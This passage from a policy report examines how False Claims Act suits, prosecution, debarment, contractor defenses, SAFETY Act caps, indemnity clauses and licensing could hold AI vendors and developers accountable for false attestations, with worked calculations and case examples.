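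Every federal appeals court that has decided the question has upheld the suits, so whistleblowers can still bring them as of December 2026. If the Supreme Court ended them, the Justice Department could still sue contractors itself, but insiders would have much less reason to tell it what they know.

### Cybersecurity settlements

In October 2021 the Justice Department announced that it would use the Act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. It reported nine such settlements, worth about $52 million, in fiscal 2025. These are some of the cases since then and from that year:

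| Company and date | What the government alleged | Payment | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | Gave the Pentagon a security score of 104, and left it in place for almost a year after a consultant had put the true score at −142 | $4.6 million | Whistleblower |
| Illumina, July 2025 | Claimed that the software in its gene-sequencing machines met security standards when it did not | $9.8 million | Former manager |
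| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025 | Submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist | $875,000 | Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | Failed to meet the security requirements in military and NASA contracts | $13 million | Whistleblower |
| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | Failed to meet security duties in contracts for building systems between 2018 and 2025 | $5 million | Former employee |

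MORSECORP is the best example of how the law can work when an attestation is false. The company had reported a nearly perfect score, but its consultant found one not far above the minimum of −203. The consultant's report made it hard for the company to say it didn't know. The company corrected the score three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

The allegations in the ILC case were broader and involved contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, according to Smoak (2026) in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*. The whistleblower's lawyers also call the $13 million settlement a record in Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* (2026). Starks (2026) reported in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*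 that ILC's parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling, and that the company did not admit liability.

The whistleblower in the Johnson Controls case, Kelly Vance, will receive $850,000, or 17% of the settlement, according to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026). Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026), in another case that a whistleblower started.

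None of the cases in the table began with a routine government inspection. This is good evidence that insiders are valuable, but the cases are little help in estimating how many false statements go unreported. A company with a loyal or very small security team may face almost no risk of being caught.

### A criminal case over FedRAMP

In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a government contractor, over a cloud platform sold to the Army and other agencies. The indictment doesn't name the contractor, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services. Accenture said it had alerted the government to the matter after an internal review.

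The Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) alleges that Hillmer falsely claimed the platform had the security controls needed for FedRAMP's highest level, despite repeated warnings that it lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. Prosecutors also allege that she hid problems from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations.

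Hillmer faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The maximum sentences are 20 years for wire fraud, 10 for major government fraud and five for each obstruction count. Prosecutors still have to prove the allegations in the indictment.

If they are right, the outside assessment that FedRAMP requires was not enough to expose the false claims, because the assessors relied partly on what the contractor showed them. The case also illustrates why it helps to name a responsible person on an attestation, since a company can't be sent to prison and its shareholders pay for any settlement.

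### When would lying be cheaper?

Suppose meeting a requirement would cost a vendor $2 million. The vendor could instead falsely attest that it complies, which would cause the government $5 million in damages.

Liability: 3 × $5 million = $15 million

Break-even chance of paying: $2 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 13%

On average, lying costs the vendor more than complying only if the chance of having to pay is above about 13%. The vendor pays only if someone discovers the lie and the government then wins or forces a settlement. If the chance of discovery is 30% and the government succeeds in 40% of discovered cases, the vendor has a 12% chance of paying. The expected cost of lying is then $1.8 million, slightly less than the cost of complying.

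The result depends heavily on the size of the damages, and on whether the vendor also loses future business:

| Situation | What the vendor would pay or lose | Chance above which lying costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages on $5 million | $15 million | 13% |
| Settlement for double damages | $10 million | 20% |
| Triple damages on $1 million | $3 million | 67% |
| Triple damages on $300,000 | $0.9 million | None; lying is cheaper even if the vendor is certain to pay |
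| Triple damages on $5 million, plus $20 million in lost profit from exclusion | $35 million | 6% |

The second row is realistic because settlements often come to about twice the government's estimated loss. These figures leave out legal fees and the penalty for each claim. A vendor that sent 36 monthly invoices would owe roughly $0.5 million to $1 million in penalties, but lying would still be profitable in the fourth row.

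The Act gives companies only a weak incentive to confess. A court may reduce the damages from triple to double if a company cooperates fully and gives investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, before any legal action begins and before it knows of any investigation. For the vendor in the example, confessing would cost $10 million for certain. Staying silent would cost less on average unless the chance of having to pay triple damages was above 67%. The Justice Department can settle for less, and would need to if it wanted companies to correct false attestations early.

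Real companies also worry about their reputation, and managers don't decide purely on averages. But the calculation suggests that the threat of triple damages isn't enough by itself to deter false attestations. Government assessors examine very few contractors, so the chance of discovery is probably far below 13% unless an insider speaks up.

### Why AI cases would be harder

If a vendor attests only that it follows NIST's AI framework, the *SuperValu* decision helps the government prove knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) explains that a company can't avoid liability just by offering a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule. If an executive wrote in an email that the company had ignored the framework completely, vague wording would be a weak defense. But the government would still have to show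 that the statement was false, which is difficult if almost any practices could count as following the framework.

A case over a false attestation can also fail if the government keeps paying after it learns of the allegations. In 2014 a jury found that Trinity Industries, which makes highway guardrails, had changed the design of a product without telling the government. The Fifth Circuit threw out the $663 million judgment in 2017, mainly because the federal highway agency had learned of the allegations and confirmed that it would still help states pay for the guardrails.

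An agency could easily get into the same position with AI. Suppose it learned that a vendor had skipped a promised safety test, but kept paying because thousands of staff relied on the model. The vendor would later argue that the test can't have mattered much. To protect a future case, the agency could object in writing, set a deadline for the test and withhold part of the payment until the vendor ran it.

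The government can approve a product despite gaps it knows about. In 2024 federal reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for a Microsoft cloud product and could not vouch for its security, but FedRAMP approved it anyway (Dudley and Burke, 2026, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*). Incomplete documentation isn't a false claim, but if officials approve a product without the evidence, they will find it harder to argue later that the evidence was essential.

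The parties would also argue over damages, because a product can work even if its attestation is false. Courts often start with the difference in value between what the government paid for and what it got. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit vacated the damages against SAIC, a contractor that had hidden conflicts of interest, because the trial judge had told the jury to ignore the value of SAIC's work. In 2025, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *SuperValu*, a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the government had lost nothing as a result.

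In a case over its cybersecurity, Aerojet Rocketdyne argued that the government had received the rocket engines it ordered. In 2022 the judge let the case go to trial, reasoning that the government had also paid for secure storage for its data. Aerojet settled for $9 million during the trial.

In the HomeRank example, the damages could depend heavily on this argument. Suppose the agency paid $5 million for the program, and its true error rate was 9% instead of the reported 4.1%. Among 10,000 eligible applicants, the program would wrongly reject 490 more than the vendor had claimed. If each mistake cost the agency $500 in appeals and corrections, its damages would be $245,000, or $735,000 when tripled. If the agency could show that it would never have bought the program and that the program was worthless, the damages would be the full $5 million, or $15 million when tripled. None of these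 figures includes the harm to the families, because damages under the Act cover only the government's losses.

This weakness is greater for frontier models. If an agency got a model for $1, triple damages on the price would be $3, plus a penalty for the invoice, although the government might also try to recover losses that the false statement caused. A dangerous model could do enormous harm to the public while costing the Treasury very little. An agency could partly fix this with a contract term that sets what the vendor owes if a specified attestation proves false. The amount would have to be a reasonable forecast of the agency's losses, because courts don't enforce purely punitive terms.

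These cases are also slow compared with AI development. In May 2025, Raytheon and the buyer of its cybersecurity business agreed to pay $8.4 million over alleged failures that had ended in 2021. A frontier developer would probably replace its model several times in four years. The threat of a later lawsuit might still make its executives more careful, but it would not get an unsafe model out of use.

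### Prosecution, termination and debarment

The criminal false-statements statute would cover some cases that the False Claims Act misses. Under it, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government faces up to five years in prison. The government does not need to have paid or lost anything, so the statute would apply to a developer that lied about a free model. The federal software attestation form warned signers about this law.

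Whistleblowers can't bring charges under the statute. Prosecutors have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and carelessness isn't enough. The statute is therefore most useful against a person who clearly knew the truth, such as an executive who signed after reading a failed test report. It would be of little use against an executive who signed without asking questions, unless prosecutors could prove that the executive deliberately avoided learning the truth.

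An agency can stop using a product without going to court. If the vendor broke the contract, the agency can end it and may be able to charge the vendor for the extra cost of a replacement. The agency can also end a contract for its own convenience, though it normally has to pay for work already done. Under the GSA clause on AI, it can suspend use of a model at any time. These are the fastest remedies, but the agency has to be able to manage without the product.

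Debarment, the most severe consequence, bars a company from new federal contracts across the government, usually for up to three years. Officials can debar a company that has not been convicted if the evidence shows that it more likely than not made false statements. They can also suspend a company during an investigation. Federal purchasing rules allow debarment only to protect the government, not to punish, so a company can often avoid it by dismissing those responsible and improving its controls.

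Debarment could put a small vendor like the maker of HomeRank out of business, and the agency could probably find another supplier. Microsoft would be harder to replace, because agencies depend on it for email, office software and cloud computing as well as AI. Existing contracts can continue after a debarment, and an agency head can make exceptions for compelling reasons. A supplier the government can't replace knows it would probably get an exception.

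In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because employees had obtained a rival's documents during a competition to launch satellites. The suspension lasted 20 months, but the Air Force made exceptions for some launches because it had so few alternatives. Officials face the same pressure to make exceptions in frontier AI, where they took an interest in Anthropic's new model within weeks of the president's order to stop using the company's products.

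Officials have more believable options for a supplier they need. They can debar only the executive who signed the false statement or the division that sold the product, and let the rest of the company keep its contracts. They can also agree not to debar a company if it accepts an outside monitor and regular tests. A large vendor would have more reason to take these options seriously, because an agency could use either one without shutting down its own computers.

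## Would these tools reduce risk or move it to someone else?

A cloud licence or an attestation rule could make AI safer overall but still leave some people worse off. Contracts can make a small vendor pay for faults in a model it didn't build. A strict licence can send training to places with weaker rules, and officials may stop checking once they have a signed form. The paperwork can drive small companies out of the market. Congress can do a lot about the contracts and the paperwork, but it is much harder to predict how much training would move, because nobody has measured this for AI.

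### Does a licence protect a company in court?

In most American states, a company that followed every safety regulation can still lose a negligence or product liability case. The jury may treat compliance as evidence of care, but it can also decide that a reasonable company would have done more than the regulations required.

Congress can change this and has done so for some products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter before sale blocked an injured patient's state-law claims, because the federal law on medical devices bars states from adding requirements. In 1996, the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had only found similar to an older one. A cloud licence is more like the 1996 case. Inspectors would have examined a building and its security, so their approval would be no basis for protecting anyone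 from a lawsuit over how a model behaves.

A licence could increase a cloud provider's liability. In many states, breaking a safety law can be enough to prove negligence. If the law required providers to check their customers, someone harmed by a customer's model might sue the provider for a careless check. Congress would have to decide whether to allow such suits. It gave banks immunity from suits over the suspicious activity reports they file, and cloud providers would probably ask for the same.

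Some recent proposals would give AI developers legal protection in exchange for approval or disclosure. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a similar California bill, SB 813, which stalled that year. Its backer, the nonprofit Fathom, planned to try again with a different kind of legal protection.

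Ball's bargain gives developers a reason to accept testing that the government hasn't made compulsory, and it is narrower than general immunity. But if a terrorist misuses a certified model, the victims can't sue the developer, and the terrorist probably can't pay. Potential victims are better off only if certification prevents enough attacks to make up for the lost compensation.

### Following the government's orders

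A supplier has a separate defense if the government told it to do the thing that caused the harm. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law displaces a state-law claim over the design of military equipment when three conditions hold:

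| Condition | Commercial AI model bought as it is | Model changed on an agency's written orders |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved reasonably precise specifications | Probably not, because the developer chose the design | Probably, for the change the agency ordered |
| The product conformed to them | There is little to compare it with | Yes, if the developer changed only what the agency asked |
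| The supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't | Depends on what the developer disclosed | Depends on what the developer disclosed |

In April 2026 the Court refused to extend the defense in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him. The Court voted 6–3 to let an injured soldier sue because the government had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did. It also repeated that the *Boyle* defense generally doesn't cover off-the-shelf products or defects that the government's specifications don't address.

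In the *Boyle* opinion's example, the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, so the manufacturer still has to meet a state's safety rules. An agency that sets a 5% error limit for HomeRank, the invented housing program, and leaves the design to the vendor is in much the same position. A general cloud licence is even less specific. Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether *Boyle* covers civilian products.

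The defense matters more when an agency asks a developer to remove a safeguard, as the Defense Department did with the usage restrictions on Claude. A developer that changed its model on written orders, after warning of the dangers, would have a fairly good defense. The law preserves the government's immunity for policy decisions like this one, so the injured person usually couldn't sue the government either and would bear the loss.

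The duty to warn also has a weakness, since it covers only dangers the supplier knows about, and a developer that never ran a test has nothing to report. Requiring developers to run named tests and attest to the results would help.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that suits like Hencely's interfere with the government's ability to wage war. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could widen contractors' protection or narrow it further. Congress has protected contractors before, for atomic weapons tests.

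### Liability caps under the SAFETY Act

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress worried that fear of lawsuits would keep companies from selling security products. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) limit a seller's liability if a terrorist attack occurs where its approved technology is in use. According to DHS's *Benefits To Your Company*, an approved seller is liable only up to the amount of insurance the department requires. Victims must sue in federal court and can't get punitive damages.

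Certification, a higher level of approval, adds a presumption that the seller qualifies for the contractor defense. The Federal Bar Association (2008) describes the presumption as rebuttable, but under the statute a victim can overcome it only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told DHS. A seller that was honest with DHS would therefore probably win even if its product was badly designed.

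Suppose an attack causes $2 billion in losses and DHS had required the seller to carry $200 million in insurance. Up to $1.8 billion would fall on the victims, their own insurers or the taxpayer. The SAFETY Act may still save lives if the product wouldn't exist without it. DHS considers whether that is the case, according to the *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012), and also whether the seller faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability.

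A program that detects explosives in luggage scans could plausibly qualify for the Act's liability protection. A general-purpose chatbot is a poor fit, because developers already sell chatbots without this protection and most of the harms chatbots might cause aren't terrorism. If Congress copied the Act for frontier AI, it would cap liability for products that companies are rushing to release anyway.

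Courts have given little guidance on the Act. *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense* (Inside Government Contracts, 2015) noted that nobody had tested the Act's protections in court in its first 13 years. MGM Resorts invoked them in 2018, after the mass shooting in Las Vegas, but settled for up to $800 million before any court decided whether they applied.

### Indemnity clauses

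In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from lawsuits. The clause can change who ends up paying, but it doesn't stop an injured person from suing either company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, says frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model.

Suppose a court awards $10 million to families whom HomeRank wrongly rejected. It finds the developer of the underlying model 80% responsible and the vendor 20%. The vendor has $3 million, and if it goes bankrupt, its creditors share that money in proportion to what it owes each.

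| Rule | Did the vendor indemnify the developer? | Developer pays | Vendor pays | Families lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | No | $8 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| Each company owes only its own share | Yes | $5.6 million | $3 million (bankrupt) | $1.4 million |
| Either company can owe the whole award | No | $8 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| Either company can owe the whole award | Yes | $7 million | $3 million (bankrupt) | Nothing |

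The clause bankrupts the vendor under both rules. It hurts the families only where each company owes just its own share, because the families then have to compete with the developer for the vendor's money. Joint and several liability, the rule in the last two rows, protects them as long as one company can pay.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would authorize joint and several liability across a frontier model's supply chain. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Companies would argue about whether fine-tuning counts as a substantial alteration. Joint and several liability could also leave a cloud provider that was 5% responsible paying all the damages if no other defendant had money left, and the provider might respond by refusing small customers.

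Agencies generally can't promise to cover a contractor's unlimited losses, because Congress hasn't set aside the money. However, a 1958 law lets the Defense Department and some other agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks to support national defense. If the department indemnified the developer of a frontier model, taxpayers would take on a risk that only the developer could reduce.

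### Can a contractor vouch for someone else's model?

A prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the government, often builds its program on a rented model. It can attest to its own tests of the finished program, but not to the developer's work on the model.

The General Services Administration's March 2026 draft of its AI contract clause made the prime contractor responsible for every AI service provider in the supply chain, as Jenner & Block explains. The agency changed this in its June draft, which let a prime contractor show that it had been careful by passing the requirements on to the developer or by getting an attestation from someone with authority there.

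The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that the major providers don't negotiate their standard terms or sign attestations for individual customers. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, but the coalition said this doesn't help a prime contractor get information from a developer. The contractor may not know that a model has changed until the developer publishes release notes. The coalition represents companies that would like fewer obligations, but it is probably right on these points, at least for small customers.

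Under the final clause, the prime contractor remains responsible but only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, Will reported. It can show compliance through the terms it passed on to subcontractors, their attestations and records of its own checks, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the government ends the contract for cause, GSA also caps what the contractor owes for removing the system at 25% of the affected order. On a $5 million order the cap is $1.25 million, so if removal cost $2 million, the agency would pay the other $750,000.

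An honest attestation would separate what the prime knows from what it has heard:

> The developer gave us a report, dated 3 August 2026, that describes its safety tests of this version of the model. We have read the report but have not repeated the tests. We tested the finished program ourselves and have attached the results.

A narrower attestation is less reassuring than a promise that the model is safe, but it lets an agency see which claims nobody has checked. A prime contractor that promised the model was safe despite warning signs could face a fraud claim.

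The coalition wanted a safe harbor for a prime contractor whose developer refuses to cooperate. That seems fair to the contractor, but it could leave no one responsible, because the developer may never have agreed to any duty towards the government. The coalition also suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with frontier developers and publish a list of those it accepts. This is better because GSA has far more bargaining power than a company selling one program, and each developer would have to answer the questions only once.

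Open-weight models make some of this easier, even though the prime often has no contract with their developers. A prime that has downloaded the weights controls the version it uses, so it can repeat its tests and knows the model won't change without its involvement.

### When work moves out of reach

Heim and colleagues write that their oversight scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption", because AI work could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. A simple calculation gives the amount of work that would have to move to cancel the benefit.

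Suppose total risk before the licence is 1. For work that stays within the licence's reach, risk falls by a share r. A share d of the work moves out of its reach and becomes m times as risky as before.

Risk from work that stays: (1 − d)(1 − r)

Risk from work that moves: d × m

Total risk falls if: (1 − d)(1 − r) + dm < 1

Rearranged: d(m − 1 + r) < r

So when m is at least 1: d < r/(m − 1 + r)

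If the licence cuts risk by 30% and moving doubles it, then r = 0.3 and m = 2, and the limit is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. If 10% of the work moved, total risk would fall by 17%. If 30% moved, it would rise by 9%. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. The table gives the limit on d for other values:

| Cut in risk where the licence applies | Moved work is 1.5 times as risky | Twice as risky | Three times as risky |
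|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 30% | 38% | 23% | 13% |
| 60% | 55% | 38% | 23% |

Nobody has measured r. It would probably be small for a licence that covered only security and record keeping, since a provider can't tell whether a model is dangerous. It could be much larger if the provider also enforced good rules for developers.

Bitcoin mining, another industry that depends on computing power, provides some evidence about d. China cracked down on it in mid-2021. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April to nothing in July, then returned to about a fifth by September, apparently because some miners were operating in secret. The American share roughly doubled, to 35%. Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated that the whole network's electricity became about 17% more carbon-intensive, so in this case moving the work made the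 pollution worse.

Frontier AI should move less easily than cryptocurrency mining did after China banned it. A ban is a much stronger reason to leave than a license. A miner can also put its machines in a shipping container, whereas a frontier developer needs specialized staff, a huge power supply and chips that the United States can refuse to export. New data centers are easier to send elsewhere, because a company can compare rules before choosing a site. Risk can also shift without anyone moving, if American developers slow down and foreign competitors catch up.

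The value of m depends on where the work goes. A data center in a country with good security and its own AI rules might be no more dangerous than one in Virginia. If m is 1, the licence reduces total risk unless all the work leaves. A poorly guarded site near a hostile intelligence service could be many times more dangerous. The average value of m may be high, because developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave. For the same reason, d should measure the share of risk that moves, not the share of companies or chips.

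By the same calculation, modest rules are sometimes the better choice. Suppose identity checks cut the risk from work that stays by 5% and drive away 1% of the work, while a full licence cuts that risk by 30% and drives away 20%. If moved work is twice as risky, both reduce total risk by about 4%, and the checks cost far less. Agreements with other countries could make the licence the better choice, because they would lower both the share of work that moves (d) and its relative risk (m).

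### Many models in a few buildings

A licence would probably concentrate frontier models in fewer, better guarded places, which could make theft less likely. Suppose ten data centers each hold one frontier model, and each has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft is about 18% a year. If two sites held five models each, and each site had a 1% chance of a breach per year, the chance would fall to about 2%. A successful thief would get five models instead of one, but one may already be enough for a government that wants to catch up with the frontier.

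Even if each of the two sites had a 9% chance of a breach, the total would be slightly lower than with ten sites. But the calculation assumes that breaches are independent, and sites with the same owner often share software, staff and passwords. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's. A similar failure at a licensed provider could expose every model at all its sites. Two very valuable targets would also attract more determined attackers than ten ordinary ones.

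Concentration clearly makes sabotage and accidents more damaging. A fire or a missile at one of two sites could disable half of the country's frontier models, including those that hospitals and banks use every day. Smith's idea of moving frontier compute to a national laboratory would have the same drawback. A regulator could limit the damage by requiring separate passwords and security teams at each site, and a protected backup of essential models elsewhere.

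### When a signature replaces a check

An attestation rule can make vendors more careful and still let more faulty programs through. Suppose 20 of the 100 programs that agencies plan to buy have a serious fault. The agencies test half of the 100, so on average they find ten faulty programs and miss ten.

Now suppose vendors have to sign an attestation, and five of them fix their programs before signing. Fifteen faulty programs remain. If the agencies trust the signatures and test only a fifth of the programs, they find three of the faulty ones and miss 12. To miss fewer than before, they would have to test more than a third of the programs.

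Officials have good reasons to do less of their own testing, since tests are expensive and they can blame the contractor who signed the form. A licence could also lead private customers to test less, because they might take "licensed" to mean that officials had found the model safe.

A scandal over French breast implants shows what can go wrong when a certification covers a company's management. The manufacturer, PIP, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. A German certification company, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality management system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe. TÜV's auditors visited the factory but didn't have to test the implants, and PIP hid the evidence before they came. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. An attestation to the NIST framework would also cover a company's management, but without a visit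 from auditors.

Mutual recognition could also leave developers unchecked. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would treat a frontier developer with a suitable safety protocol as complying with part of the state's rules if it accepted the European Union's requirements or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. This would spare developers duplicate work, but if the federal agency assumed that Illinois was checking the developer, neither government would be checking it.

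The law could require licence holders to state what inspectors examined. American companies that sell shares to the public already have to say that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved the investment. A licensed cloud provider might similarly have to tell customers that officials inspected its security but not the models it hosts.

### Small suppliers

The cost of an attestation depends more on the number of questions than on the size of the contract. If answering them takes $50,000 of staff time, it adds 1% to the cost of a $5 million order and 25% to a $200,000 order. Some small vendors would stop bidding, and agencies would become more dependent on a few large ones.

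The Government Accountability Office found that the number of small businesses with Defense Department contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020. Paperwork is one possible reason, and another is that the department had been combining purchases into larger contracts.

Exempting small vendors from the safety requirements would be a mistake, since a program from a ten-person company can reject as many eligible families as one from a large company. Making the requirements cheaper to meet would be better. An agency could run the test itself on its own files, or accept one set of answers for all its orders. In its 2023 blueprint, Microsoft suggested that the proposed NIST program office prepare guidance for small and medium-sized organizations. PSC asked GSA to phase in its AI clause, which would also help companies without a legal department.

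### Who should keep the liability?

The best place for liability is usually the company that can do most to prevent the harm. For a fault in a frontier model, that is the developer, while the vendor can do more about how its program uses the model. Four remedies would help to keep it there, though each has a cost:

| Remedy | What it would prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developers stay liable, whatever their contracts say | Small vendors paying for faults they can't fix | Developers may raise prices or refuse risky customers |
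| Compulsory insurance | Victims going unpaid when a company fails | Insurers may not offer enough cover |
| No automatic safe harbor | Companies doing only the minimum | Less reason to join a voluntary scheme |
| Tests and advice for small firms | Small vendors leaving the market | Costs taxpayers money |

Congress could stop developers from using contracts to escape liability. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would make both developers and the companies that deploy AI systems liable for harm. A separate title of the bill covers "unconscionable liability limitations". The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not let companies limit their liability to injured people by contract.

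Retained liability works only if victims can win in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or establish who should be liable. The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which may be just as difficult if the evidence is on the developer's computers. Records that licensed cloud providers had to keep could help victims prove both carelessness and causation.

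Strict liability also can't deter a developer from risking more than it owns. A company worth $50 billion loses at most $50 billion, whether its model does $60 billion or $1 trillion of damage. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that regulation is useful in cases like this, and that using it with liability can make sense. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) combined permits based on private audits with changes to civil liability.

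Insurance could pay for some of the harm that a developer can't afford to cover itself, and insurers have a reason to inspect what they insure. But they have little data for setting prices, and some have been reducing their coverage of AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use new standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

Nuclear power offers one model. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor's owner must contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is the limit on liability unless Congress acts. A similar fund for frontier AI would give developers a strong reason to complain about a careless competitor. But it would have only about a dozen contributors, so it would be much smaller unless each paid far more than a reactor owner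 does.

A safe harbor can be reasonable if its conditions are strict and companies readily lose it for breaking them. Courts could treat a licence as evidence of care only on the matters that inspectors examined, and disregard it if the company had hidden a bad test result. Congress could go further for small prime contractors and protect them from claims over faults in a developer's model, provided that they passed on the developer's warnings and the developer had accepted liability directly to the public. If the developer refused to accept liability, the agency would know before it bought the program.
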